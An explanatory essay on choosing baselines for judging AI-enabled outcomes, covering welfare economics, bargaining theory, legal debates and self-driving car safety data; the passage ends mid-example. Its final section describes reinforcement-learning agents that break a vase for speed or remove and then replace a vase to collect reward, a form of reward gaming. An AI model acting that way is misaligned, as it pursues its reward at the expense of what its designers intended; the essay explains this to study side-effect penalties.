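# Should AI-enabled outcomes be judged against the status quo or an ideal baseline?

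## What a baseline is and how it can change a verdict

A baseline is the situation someone compares an outcome with when they call it better, worse, harmful or fair. Every such judgement has one, though people often leave it unstated. Someone who calls a new tax harmful may mean that it will make people poorer than they are now, poorer than they would be without it, or poorer than they would be under a better tax. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, so people who agree about all the tax's effects can still disagree about whether it is harmful.

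Artificial intelligence (AI) makes it harder to choose a baseline because it may change the world a good deal with or without a particular policy. If it does, the present is a poor guide to what would happen if nobody acted, and the best outcome the technology allows may be far better than either. Economists, bargaining theorists and lawyers faced the same difficulty long before AI and developed most of the tools for handling it.

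### One policy, several baselines

Suppose a country has two equal-sized groups, workers and the owners of firms. Each group has an income of 50 today, in units that are worth the same to everyone. AI is already spreading through the economy, and if the government does nothing, wages will fall and profits will rise until workers have 30 and owners have 80. The government is considering an AI policy, such as faster adoption combined with retraining, that would leave workers with 45 and owners with 95. Its economists believe the best achievable arrangement with the same technology would give each group 90.

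| State of affairs | Workers | Owners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| If nobody acts | 30 | 80 | 110 |
| Under the AI policy | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Best achievable | 90 | 90 | 180 |

The *status quo* is the world as it is now, or as it was at a named date. Compared with today, the policy leaves workers 5 worse off and owners 45 better off, so a trade union could truthfully tell its members that they will be poorer. Governments routinely make such comparisons. *Gaming the Past*, a study of the administrative state, uses the term "historic baselines" for points in the past that ground a policy goal, and finds them in budgeting, tax, criminal sentencing and environmental protection. People can look up how things stood at a fixed date, but the baseline becomes outdated, and does so sooner when the world is changing fast.

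The *projected baseline* is what would happen from now on without the proposal, and it can be better or worse than the status quo. Measured from this baseline, the same policy brings workers and owners 15 each. Circular A-4, the 2003 US federal guidance on analysing regulations, directs agencies to compare a rule with this kind of baseline. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the White House budget office replaced the 2003 version in 2023, then reinstated it in February 2025.

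*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a toy world to quantify the gap between a frozen present and a projection. The state of the world is a position on a 48-by-48 grid, which has one square that people want to be near and one that they want to avoid. Thanks to past human effort, the world starts fairly close to the wanted square, and it tends to drift closer as the effort continues. Each step's reward counts for a tenth less than the one before. On this measure, staying at the starting position forever is worth about 4.1, while letting people carry on without any AI agent is worth about 7.8. The paper draws the line between a beneficial and a detrimental agent at the higher figure. An agent that achieved 6 would look like progress compared with the starting position, but it would count as detrimental because people would have done better without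 it.

Projections also have weaknesses. They are estimates, so they are easier to dispute than today's wages. They also take the parties' future actions as given. Measured against a projection, a robbery victim who hands over a wallet to avoid being hurt is better off. Similarly, part of the projected fall in wages from 50 to 30 comes from owners choosing to replace staff, so owners who cite the fall as a reason for workers to welcome 45 are citing the effect of their own plans.

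Defining harm also requires choosing a baseline. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) presents the most widely accepted account, which compares how well off a person is with how well off that person would have been had the agent not acted. The paper then generalises the account to allow comparison with any chosen default action. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, count an event as harmful when it causes a person's utility to fall below a default level, and they accept that people may disagree about the default. In one of their cases, a hospital uses an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately overall than doctors do. The system misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this with a diagnosis by a human, after which the patient would probably have lived. The hospital may answer that using the system is the best policy, and that only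 the outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. The two sides can agree on every medical fact and still disagree about whether the patient was harmed.

When parties negotiate, an outcome can also be compared with the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives the example of a country negotiating with the European Union over the tariff it will charge on European goods while it prepares to join. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays but the accession process ends, so the disagreement point differs from the status quo. Agreement needs everyone's consent, so any one party can bring about disagreement. In the invented example, failed talks between workers and owners might lead to strikes and closed plants that leave workers with 20 and owners with 60. If the law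 kept existing contracts in force until both sides had signed new ones, failure would leave each side with 50. *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem* (Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator, 1977) includes the status quo and the disagreement point separately in one model, and the final division depends on both.

A *no-interaction baseline* is what each party would have if it had never dealt with the other. Workers might farm and trade among themselves, while owners might have machines with nobody to run them. This baseline appeals to people who suspect that the disagreement point already reflects threats or past exploitation. But it requires an estimate of a history that never happened, and the example doesn't include one.

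The *veil of ignorance* is a device for choosing principles without knowing which position one will occupy. Someone behind the veil who cares most about the worst position will prefer the policy, where the worse-off group has 45, to the projection, where it has 30. The same person will prefer today, where nobody has less than 50, to the policy. Someone who goes by the average will prefer the policy (70) to both the projection (55) and today (50). The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls had a long dispute over which rule to follow. The veil removes a chooser's bias towards their own group, but it does not settle whether today's world is still an option, and the cautious chooser's verdict on the policy depends on that.

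Finally, the *ideal baseline* is the best outcome judged achievable, and shortfalls are measured against it. The policy's total of 140 is 78% of the ideal total of 180. In practice, the ideal may be hard to know. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) describes a benchmark called ideal social alignment, in which an AI system carries out the complete and well-defined preferences of a whole society. Korinek and Balwit regard it as unattainable because members of a society disagree, and no general method combines their separate rankings into one consistent ranking without letting a single person dictate it. This leaves a partial ordering, the set of comparisons on which people more or less agree. For instance, workers and owners would both rank the ideal above today, but they would disagree about how to rank today and the policy.

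### Improvement, fairness and loss

Much of the apparent conflict between these baselines comes from using them to answer the same question. Whether the policy is an improvement depends on how it compares with what would otherwise happen, or with what people have now, not with the ideal. An outcome at 78% of the ideal may be much better or much worse than either. Marklund and colleagues make this complaint about theoretical work on AI, where researchers usually measure an agent's performance by its distance from the optimum. This can show that an agent is suboptimal, but not whether it does any harm.

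Judging fairness requires a baseline to which the parties have some claim. The fact that workers will have 30 if nobody acts does not mean they are entitled to only 30. A policy can therefore leave everyone better off than projected and still divide the gains badly. Separately, the policy falls 40 short of the ideal total. That shortfall is useful for deciding whether to keep looking for a better policy, but it is not by itself a reason to reject this one in the meantime.

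The economist Harold Demsetz objected in 1969 to analysts who skip this last distinction. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) reproduces a passage in which he describes a "nirvana approach": the analyst finds a gap between an ideal and an existing institution and concludes that the institution is inefficient. Demsetz wanted analysts to compare institutions that could really exist, all of them flawed, but he allowed that an ideal could supply the standard for measuring every practical alternative. Using an ideal that way does little harm, but it is a mistake to measure only the proposal against it. The policy falls 40 short of the ideal total and the projection falls 70 short, so an analyst who measures both will still rank the policy higher.

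*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that before an organisation adopts a machine-learning model, the model has to beat what the organisation does now, which may be a manual rule, an informal bias or nothing at all. Writing that practice down is often embarrassing, and many organisations resist it. Without a written record, according to the paper, people can keep changing what counts as a good enough model. The advice is sound for deciding whether to deploy, but it sets a low bar where current practice is unjust, because a model can beat a biased procedure and still be biased.

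### The Pareto criterion and the compensation test

Welfare economics has two standard tests for an improvement, and both need a baseline. A change is a *Pareto improvement* if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off relative to that baseline. The AI policy is a Pareto improvement over the projection, because both groups gain 15, but not over the status quo, because workers lose 5.

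The criterion leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked. It can't rank today against the projection, because workers prefer today and owners prefer the projection. It also can't rank the policy against the ideal, because owners have 95 under the policy and would have 90 under the ideal. Once the policy is in force, owners would lose 5 by moving to the ideal. If the country had moved directly to the ideal, they would have gained 40 compared with today, or 10 compared with the projection. A reform can therefore give one group a reason to block a better reform later, because it changes the status quo.

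Nearly every real reform makes some people worse off, and economists wanted a way to evaluate such reforms. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* traces the usual test to articles that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks published in 1939. A change passes this *compensation test* if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. Kaldor's example was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, the British restrictions on grain imports. The repeal hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. Kaldor thought economists only had to show that the gains could cover the losses, and that whether to compensate the landowners was a political question.

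The AI policy passes the compensation test against both baselines. Compared with today, owners could give workers the 5 they need to get back to 50 and still have 90, up from 50. Compared with the projection, nobody has lost anything. When there is only one good and people can transfer it freely, the test just compares totals, and 140 exceeds both 100 and 110. The change from today to the projection also passes, because 110 exceeds 100, even though workers lose 20 and no one pays them back.

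With more than one good, the test can give contradictory results. Tibor Scitovsky proved this in 1941. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) discusses a small example that the legal philosopher Jules Coleman devised. In it, two people have some wheat and some cotton, and each would rather have one unit of each good than two units of just one.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
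|---|---|---|
| State A | 2 wheat | 1 cotton |
| State B | 1 wheat | 2 cotton |

Suppose they are in state A and someone proposes a move to B. After the move, person 2 could give person 1 a unit of cotton. Person 1 would then have one unit of each good, which is better than the original two of wheat, and person 2 would have one unit of cotton, as before, so the move passes. Now suppose they are in state B and someone proposes a move to A. After that move, person 1 could give person 2 a unit of wheat. Person 2 would then have one unit of each good, which is better than two of cotton, and person 1 would have one unit of wheat, as in B. This move also passes, so the test favors leaving whichever state they start in.

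Scitovsky's remedy was to require that a change pass the test and that its reversal fail it. Under that rule, neither A nor B is better than the other. Feldman explains that Paul Samuelson found even this too weak because it still starts from particular divisions of the goods. In 1950 Samuelson proposed that one situation is better than another only if, for every division possible in the worse one, the better one allows a superior division. This standard does not depend on who had what at the start, but it leaves a great many policies without a verdict.

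Just and colleagues argue that the reversal is a curiosity with little practical importance. If the economy's productive possibilities stay fixed, a reversal requires that at least one of the goods be inferior, meaning that people want less of it as they grow richer. If technology changes, a reversal requires that the new technology allow more of some combinations of goods and less of others, whereas progress normally expands the whole range. Reversals also disappear if the winners actually compensate the losers, or if one of the two states is already as good as any the economy could reach. In Coleman's example, one could turn a unit of wheat into a unit of cotton and do better than either A or B. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abandon cost-benefit analysis. It is weaker where both options fall short of the best, as policies usually do, and the theory of second best deals with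 such comparisons. A policy that brought many more automated services and much less privacy might well make some combinations of goods newly possible while ruling out others, which would leave room for a reversal.

Even for a single person, the starting point affects the size of a gain. Feldman describes two measures that Hicks worked out. One is the most that Adam could give up after a change and still be as well off as before it. The other is the least that Adam would need to receive, without the change, to be as well off as he would be with it. If relative prices shift, the two sums generally differ, so moving from one situation to another and back can register as a gain followed by a larger loss.

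### Dividing the gains

Passing the compensation test leaves open how much the owners ought to hand over. Suppose that workers and owners can divide the policy's total of 140 in any way they like, through wages, taxes or a lump sum. Let *w* and *o* be their shares, and let *a* and *b* be what workers and owners respectively would get if the talks failed. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement point:

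(*w* − *a*) × (*o* − *b*), where *w* + *o* = 140.

The two gains add up to 140 − *a* − *b* however the parties divide the money, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Each side therefore receives its disagreement payoff plus half of the surplus. For workers this comes to

*w* = (140 + *a* − *b*) / 2.

| If talks fail (workers/owners) | Surplus to divide | Nash division of 140 |
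|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 40 | 70/70 |
| 20/60 | 60 | 50/90 |
| 30/80 | 30 | 45/95 |

If failure means that today's contracts continue, the Nash solution gives each side 70. If failure means strikes and closures, workers get 50 and owners 90. If failure means that the economy follows its projected path, workers get 45 and owners 95, which is the government's proposal. Someone who starts from the projection can therefore defend the package as an even split of the gains, while someone who starts from today's contracts will find workers 25 short of their share.

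In the formula for *w*, only the difference between *a* and *b* affects the division. Each side therefore has an interest in making failure worse for the other, even if that also makes failure somewhat worse for itself. In the case where failure would leave both sides with 50, suppose that owners can credibly threaten a shutdown that would reduce workers to 20 and themselves to 40. The Nash division moves from 70/70 to 60/80. The owners gain 10 from the threat without carrying it out, although carrying it out would hurt both sides. Esteban and Sakovics point out that in standard theory the disagreement point is the result of some presumably wasteful interaction after talks fail. The division can therefore depend on a prediction about who would win a fight.

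John Nash's original treatment kept such threats out. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who are equally skilled at bargaining and who cannot affect each other's well-being except by mutual consent. Nash set each person's utility at zero for the case of no cooperation and then derived the product rule from conditions that a reasonable agreement ought to meet. Kıbrıs gives them in modern form:

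- No other feasible agreement makes someone better off without making anyone worse off.
- If the parties' situations are symmetrical, they get equal payoffs.
- The choice of units for measuring either party's utility makes no difference.
- If some options disappear, and the agreement that the parties would have chosen is still available, they still choose it.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all of these conditions. The proof for two parties is short. Choose units so that disagreement gives each party 0 and the point with the largest product gives each party 1. No feasible pair of utilities can then add up to more than 2, since some mixture of such a pair with the point (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible options therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set whose best symmetrical point is (1, 1). The rule has to choose that point in the larger set, so it has to choose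 it in the smaller one too.

Kıbrıs distinguishes two ways of reading the result. Nash meant it as a prediction of what rational bargainers will agree on, and *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) later gave this reading some support. It models parties who take turns making offers and want to settle either because delay is costly or because the talks may break down. As these pressures become very small, the outcome approaches the Nash solution, provided that the modeller has picked the right disagreement point. The rule can also be read as advice to an arbitrator, but this reading needs more defence. If workers would suffer more than owners from a breakdown, that explains why they will probably settle for less, but it is hardly a reason why they should.

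Attitudes to risk raise a similar doubt. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, the European Union wants a low rate and the candidate country wants a high one. If both are indifferent to risk, the Nash solution is half the maximum rate. If only the candidate becomes more averse to risk, the solution falls to one third of the maximum, so the more cautious party gets less. The even splits in the workers-and-owners example depend on treating income as an adequate measure of utility for both groups. Workers with few savings might dislike risk more than owners do, and the rule would then give them less than 70 even if failure to agree left each group with 50.

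### Baselines without agreed entitlements

If workers are entitled to their present income of 50, the AI policy takes 5 from them. If owners are instead entitled to whatever automation earns, the policy gives workers 15 to which they had no claim. We can't settle which description is right with economic data. The problem is familiar in law, where the law professor Rick Hills calls it "Baseline Hell". In *Anti-discrimination law in Baseline Hell*, Hills (2020) defines this as the condition that arises when norms about property are so contested that people can describe any change in the status quo as either the exercise of a right or the invasion of one.

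Hills discusses *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*, in which the US Supreme Court allowed a company with religious objections to leave contraception out of its employees' health insurance. The employees lost something that belonged to them if the baseline is the Affordable Care Act, which provided for the coverage. But if the baseline is the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, as the court read it, the company merely kept its own money, and the employees were claiming someone else's property. Saying that the decision harmed the employees assumes that the Affordable Care Act sets the baseline, which was the point in dispute. Hills would rather leave talk of harm aside in such cases and argue openly about the moral worth of the beliefs behind the requested exemption. That avoids the circular reasoning, but it requires a moral argument that many liberals would prefer the state to stay out of.

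Grimmelmann, Reid and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Generative Baseline Hell and the Regulation of Machine-Learning Foundation Models*, applied the idea to AI. They were responding to a scandal about Google's Gemini, which had been asked for a picture of a German soldier in 1943 and produced racially diverse people in Nazi uniform. Critics blamed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to each user's request, and demanded a neutral system. Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that calling a system biased makes sense only if it has departed from a neutral baseline, and that a general-purpose model has none. Removing the instructions would not produce one, because developers have already chosen the training data, the design of the model and the people who rate its answers. A model that draws nearly every doctor as a white man, because its training data over-represent white men,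 is no more neutral than a model with instructions to vary the pictures.

Some technologies have a plausible neutral baseline. An internet provider can pass on all packets without regard to their content, and a regulator can then discuss which exceptions to allow. A search engine has no such option, because it is useful only if it ranks some results above others, and no objective fact determines which cat video is the cutest. Generative models are even more open-ended. Grimmelmann and colleagues consider using the user's own wishes as the standard and find it only partly helpful. A person who asks for a picture of a doctor may want the profession as it is or as they imagine it, and a system's answers to millions of people also affect those who never asked. Technical tests do not avoid the problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026)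 argues that whoever picks a metric for an AI system's alignment has already decided how good is good enough and whose errors and losses to take seriously.

Grimmelmann and colleagues propose that regulators judge particular applications, since a narrower purpose makes it clearer what would count as failure. If a school uses a chatbot as a history tutor, pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers are a failure even when a pupil asks for them, because the tutor's purpose is historical accuracy. A general chatbot has no purpose more specific than talking with its users, some of whom want a fair answer, others a challenge or just entertainment.

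## Self-driving cars: as safe as human drivers or nearly perfect

Before regulators allow self-driving cars on public roads without human supervision, they have to decide how safe the cars must be. They could admit the cars once they crash less often than human drivers do, which makes today's driving the baseline. Or they could wait until the cars hardly ever crash, which comes close to an ideal baseline. If regulators choose the lower standard, some people will die in crashes that a better machine would have avoided, while holding out for the higher one means people will die during the wait in crashes that an imperfect machine would have avoided.

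### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, estimated road deaths under three possible US policies in *The Enemy of Good: Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* (2017). The policies would allow self-driving cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Nobody could say how quickly people would adopt the cars or how quickly the cars would improve, so Kalra and Groves used 500 scenarios with different assumptions about introduction, adoption and improvement.

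Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* quotes the report's finding that the 10% policy saved more lives than waiting in the short term under nearly all conditions, and in the long term under all of them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* puts the difference at hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. About 35,000 people a year were dying on American roads at the time. Waiting saved nearly as many lives only where the cars improved rapidly without wide use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

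A hypothetical example shows how such large numbers arise. Suppose a country has 10,000 road deaths a year. Its self-driving cars are now 10% safer than the average driver, and once on the road they improve by 8 percentage points a year until they are 90% safer. Software updates deliver every improvement to cars already sold. Once the country allows the cars, their share of all driving grows by 5 percentage points a year.

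| Policy | Deaths avoided in 30 years |
|---|---|
| Allow the cars now | 175,700 |
| Wait until they are 90% safer, which takes 10 years | 94,500 |
| Wait until they are 90% safer, which takes 15 years | 54,000 |
| Allow the cars now, but they never improve | 20,500 |

Waiting leads to about 81,000 more deaths even if engineers learn just as fast on test tracks and in simulation, because the country starts replacing human drivers ten years later. If engineers learn more slowly without driving on public roads, waiting leads to another 40,500 deaths. Early release saves the most lives only because the cars improve afterwards. If they stayed 10% safer than human drivers forever, waiting would save many more lives.

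### The crash record so far

No American regulator adopted any of these thresholds. Companies instead started in a few cities, and Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has the most public data. Waymo (2026) reported on September 24 that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer crashes that injured someone than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. It estimates that they also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 95% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone.

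The percentages correspond to about 182 injury crashes, compared with 1,023 expected from average human driving, and about 3 serious ones, compared with 58 expected. Assuming the counts vary randomly, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 79% to 85% for injury crashes and 85% to 99% for serious ones. These intervals treat the human rate as exact, so they don't account for any error in it.

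Researchers outside Waymo have reached similar results. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The institute's researchers read the federal crash reports, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and kept the 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, a 68% reduction. Because there were so few crashes, the uncertainty range for that reduction is about 60% to 76%. For injury crashes, the institute found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

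Waymo's safety advantage varies widely by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where average driving would have produced 404. They had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes against an expected 72, and 7 injury crashes with pedestrians against an expected 93. The reduction was proportionally much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against an expected 169, and these made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) had already found the largest reduction at intersections after 56.7 million miles.

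When a driverless car and a human-driven car are in a rear-end crash, the human driver has usually hit the driverless car from behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses federal reports from every operator and compares only the mix of crashes, which requires no mileage data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, compared with 100 for human-driven cars. Driverless cars could lower this ratio by braking suddenly and causing people to hit them. Jang checked rear-end crashes for this bias and found no sign of it, since driverless cars were stationary at impact no more often than human-driven ones.

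Waymo's record gives little support to the assumption in RAND's model that self-driving cars improve mainly by driving on public roads. An earlier comparison, which Jang cites, found 80% fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles. Waymo's mileage has since grown almost fortyfold, but the reduction has barely changed. However, the early estimate was based on few crashes and used a different benchmark. Waymo has also since moved into new cities, so its cars may have improved while their task got harder.

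There is still no firm result for deaths, the measure RAND used. Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for each road death, so at that rate only about three deaths would be expected in the 271 million miles Waymo has recorded. Waymo therefore does not report fatal crashes as a separate category. Its cars also drive in favourable conditions, since they are restricted to pre-mapped urban roads, as analysts cited by Quartz (2026) have pointed out. The fleet is still tiny, and all its recorded miles come to less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in one year.

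### Which human driver

To compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, the company's researchers have to construct a human crash rate. They use police records to count the passenger vehicles that crash in the counties where Waymo operates, then divide by the miles that people drive such vehicles there, leaving out freeways. They count vehicles rather than crashes because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing crashes by miles would make people look nearly twice as safe as they are. They then give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous.

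Finally, they correct for injury crashes that people don't report to the police, which the US road safety agency estimates at 32% of all injury crashes. Waymo, by contrast, has to report all of its own. The correction raises the human rate from about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles to 3.77. Without it, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82%. Some correction is clearly right, but this one relies on a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ from city to city.

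| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's cars crash at fairly similar rates in all five places, while the human rate in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix. Most of the difference between Waymo's 71% reduction in Phoenix and its 90% reduction in San Francisco therefore comes from how often human drivers crash in each city. In Atlanta, Waymo has one of its highest rates of injury crashes but also one of its largest reductions relative to human drivers.

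The average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo calls its benchmark the "status quo" and says it measures the cars' effect on current crash rates. In some of its other research, the company uses a stricter model, an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. In simulations of fatal crashes that Waymo published in 2022, this model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. That lead is far narrower than 82%, although both were responding to crashes that someone else had started.

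Nobody has measured the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. If impaired and distracted people drove 10% of all miles and accounted for half of the injury crashes, everyone else would have about 2.1 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 68% lower. To match Waymo, attentive drivers would have to crash 82% less often than the average driver.

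Newer human-driven cars appear to be only somewhat safer than the average. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury liability claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than those built from 2018 to 2021. This implies that the newer cars had about a fifth fewer injury claims than the average. Many of them have driver assistance, but they also differ in who drives them and how well they protect people, so the study does not isolate the effect of driver assistance. According to Waymo, automatic emergency braking halves rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of the total. Fitting it to every car would therefore prevent roughly one crash in eight. The projected baseline is somewhat safer than the status quo and will become safer still as old cars leave the road.

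Some of the cars' advantage also comes from driving empty, when there is nobody inside to hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Jang found that 28% of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of the human ones, and that unoccupied cars accounted for about 42% of this gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen just as much as injuries. That is good evidence that the cars have fewer hard collisions. But a taxi's purpose is to carry passengers, so the miles it drives with them matter too. If half the miles were empty everywhere, Waymo would have about 1.34 injury crashes for every million miles with a passenger, which is 64% below the average driver's rate. Human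 taxi drivers also cover many miles between fares, but no public data allow a comparison with them.

### What the law requires

Britain has chosen a standard above the average driver. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must draw up safety principles with two aims: authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads in Great Britain should be safer than they would be without them. British courts already apply the careful and competent standard, because driving below it is the offence of careless driving. But a court judges one person's conduct on one occasion, while a regulator needs a crash rate, and there isn't one for careful drivers. In June 2025 the government said it would permit small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 and put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

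The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. Each manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking account of crash data, the performance of carefully driven vehicles and the state of the art. The regulation suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative figure, which is one death per 300 million miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. A separate United Nations regulation, for cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, defines a model of a careful driver. This driver reacts within 0.75 seconds of perceiving a danger and then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, and the system should avoid any collision that the driver could have avoided. Engineers can use such a model, unlike a crash rate, to test a car before it drives on public roads.

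French railway engineers use a principle called *globalement au moins équivalent*, or "globally at least equivalent". A new transport system must be at least as safe overall for passengers, staff and third parties as existing systems that provide a comparable service. France extended the principle to automated road transport by decree in 2021. Because the requirement applies to overall safety, a designer can accept more of one risk in return for less of another. A driverless shuttle could therefore have a new kind of failure if it had fewer crashes overall. The result depends on which existing system the shuttle is compared with, just as Waymo's figures depend on the choice of driver. A shuttle that replaces private cars faces an easier test than one that replaces a bus, because buses are much safer than cars.

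### Demsetz's objection to the ideal baseline

Demsetz criticized the "nirvana approach" of measuring a real arrangement only against an ideal, and his criticism applies directly to the demand for nearly perfect cars. He was answering his fellow economist Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that free markets invest too little in invention. Demsetz found three mistakes in Arrow's reasoning, which he called "the grass is always greener", "the fallacy of the free lunch" and "the people could be different".

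All three mistakes are easy to make about cars. A regulator who rejects an imperfect car may assume that the roads are better without it, although the alternative is today's traffic and the deaths it causes. Delay looks harmless because no one can identify the people the cars would have saved. And a critic who points out that a sober, attentive person would have avoided a particular crash may forget that many drivers are not sober or attentive. The British standard avoids this last mistake because it requires careful driving from a machine, which engineers can change, and does not assume that people will drive carefully. It would still do harm if it kept out a car that was better than actual drivers but worse than careful ones.

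Demsetz's argument is strongest when everyone shares the benefits, but the new risks of self-driving cars may fall on different people. Someone who never drinks or texts at the wheel might have half the average risk of a crash. In a car that is only 10% safer than the average driver, that person's risk would rise by 80%. Pedestrians and cyclists never chose to take part. Adding up lives saved offsets one person's added risk against another's gain, much as the compensation test does with money, except that nobody can compensate the dead. This is a serious objection to RAND's 10% policy. It is much weaker against cars with 82% fewer injury crashes, which would make the same careful driver about 64% safer. Waymo's record also shows no group of road users becoming less safe while others gain, since injury crashes are down by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists.

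Public trust is a harder problem for early release, because people do not judge a technology by its crash rate alone. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025) reported public concern about odd incidents alongside the safety figures. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, saying among other things that the company had withheld information, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in late 2024.

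In the invented country, the cars save only 620 lives in their first three years, because they are few and not yet very good. If a scandal then takes them off the road, and they return 90% safer than human drivers but a year later than they would have arrived under a policy of waiting, the country ends up with about 8,400 more deaths than if it had waited. A regulator who expects such a reaction has a reason to require a higher safety standard, even without believing in perfection. Cruise's case supports only part of this reasoning. Waymo kept operating in the same city and expanded, and much of the damage came from what Cruise told regulators afterwards, which a stricter crash standard would not have prevented.

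A low standard might also remove the pressure to improve. Once a company has permission to operate, it may prefer to spend its money on more cars instead of better ones, and the invented country avoids only 20,500 deaths if the cars never improve. But a regulator can set one standard for entry and raise it later. The French principle can work this way, because each safer system that enters service may become the one that the next must match. A company whose cars were 10% safer than human drivers would then lose its permission to operate once a rival's cars were 80% safer.

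A rising standard requires crash rates for every company, and American regulators do not have them. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, but not the miles they drive or whether a person was supervising. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 50 crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, another robotaxi company, that were serious enough for a police report. It could not calculate a rate for either company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

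## Programmed agents that are penalised for side effects

Around 2018, several groups of AI researchers programmed a baseline into artificial agents and watched how the agents behaved. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer decides what earns reward, and anything the designer forgets to include has no effect on what the agent learns. If a robot earns reward for crossing a room quickly and a vase stands on the shortest path, the robot will knock the vase over to save a second. Because nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, the researchers looked for a general penalty that would reduce the reward whenever the agent moved the world away from some baseline state.

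Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the agent's total reward at each step as

*r* − β × *d*(*s*, *b*).

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the present state of the world, *b* is the baseline state, *d* measures how far *s* deviates from *b*, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban on irreversible changes, which would prevent an agent from ever making an omelette because breaking eggs is irreversible. With a suitable β, the agent would break eggs to make an omelette but would not break the vase to save a second, because the reward outweighs the penalty only in the first case.

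### One vase and three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind compared baselines in a toy world with a conveyor belt. A vase travels along the belt and will break if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off, and then has nothing more to do for the rest of the 20-step trial.

An example with invented numbers shows what each baseline does. The vase will break after step 5 if nobody touches it, and the agent loses 2 points for every step on which the vase is whole in one state and broken in the other. The agent can take the vase off in step 2 and keep it safe. It can also take the vase off in step 2, collect the reward, and put it back in step 5, in which case the vase breaks after step 8.

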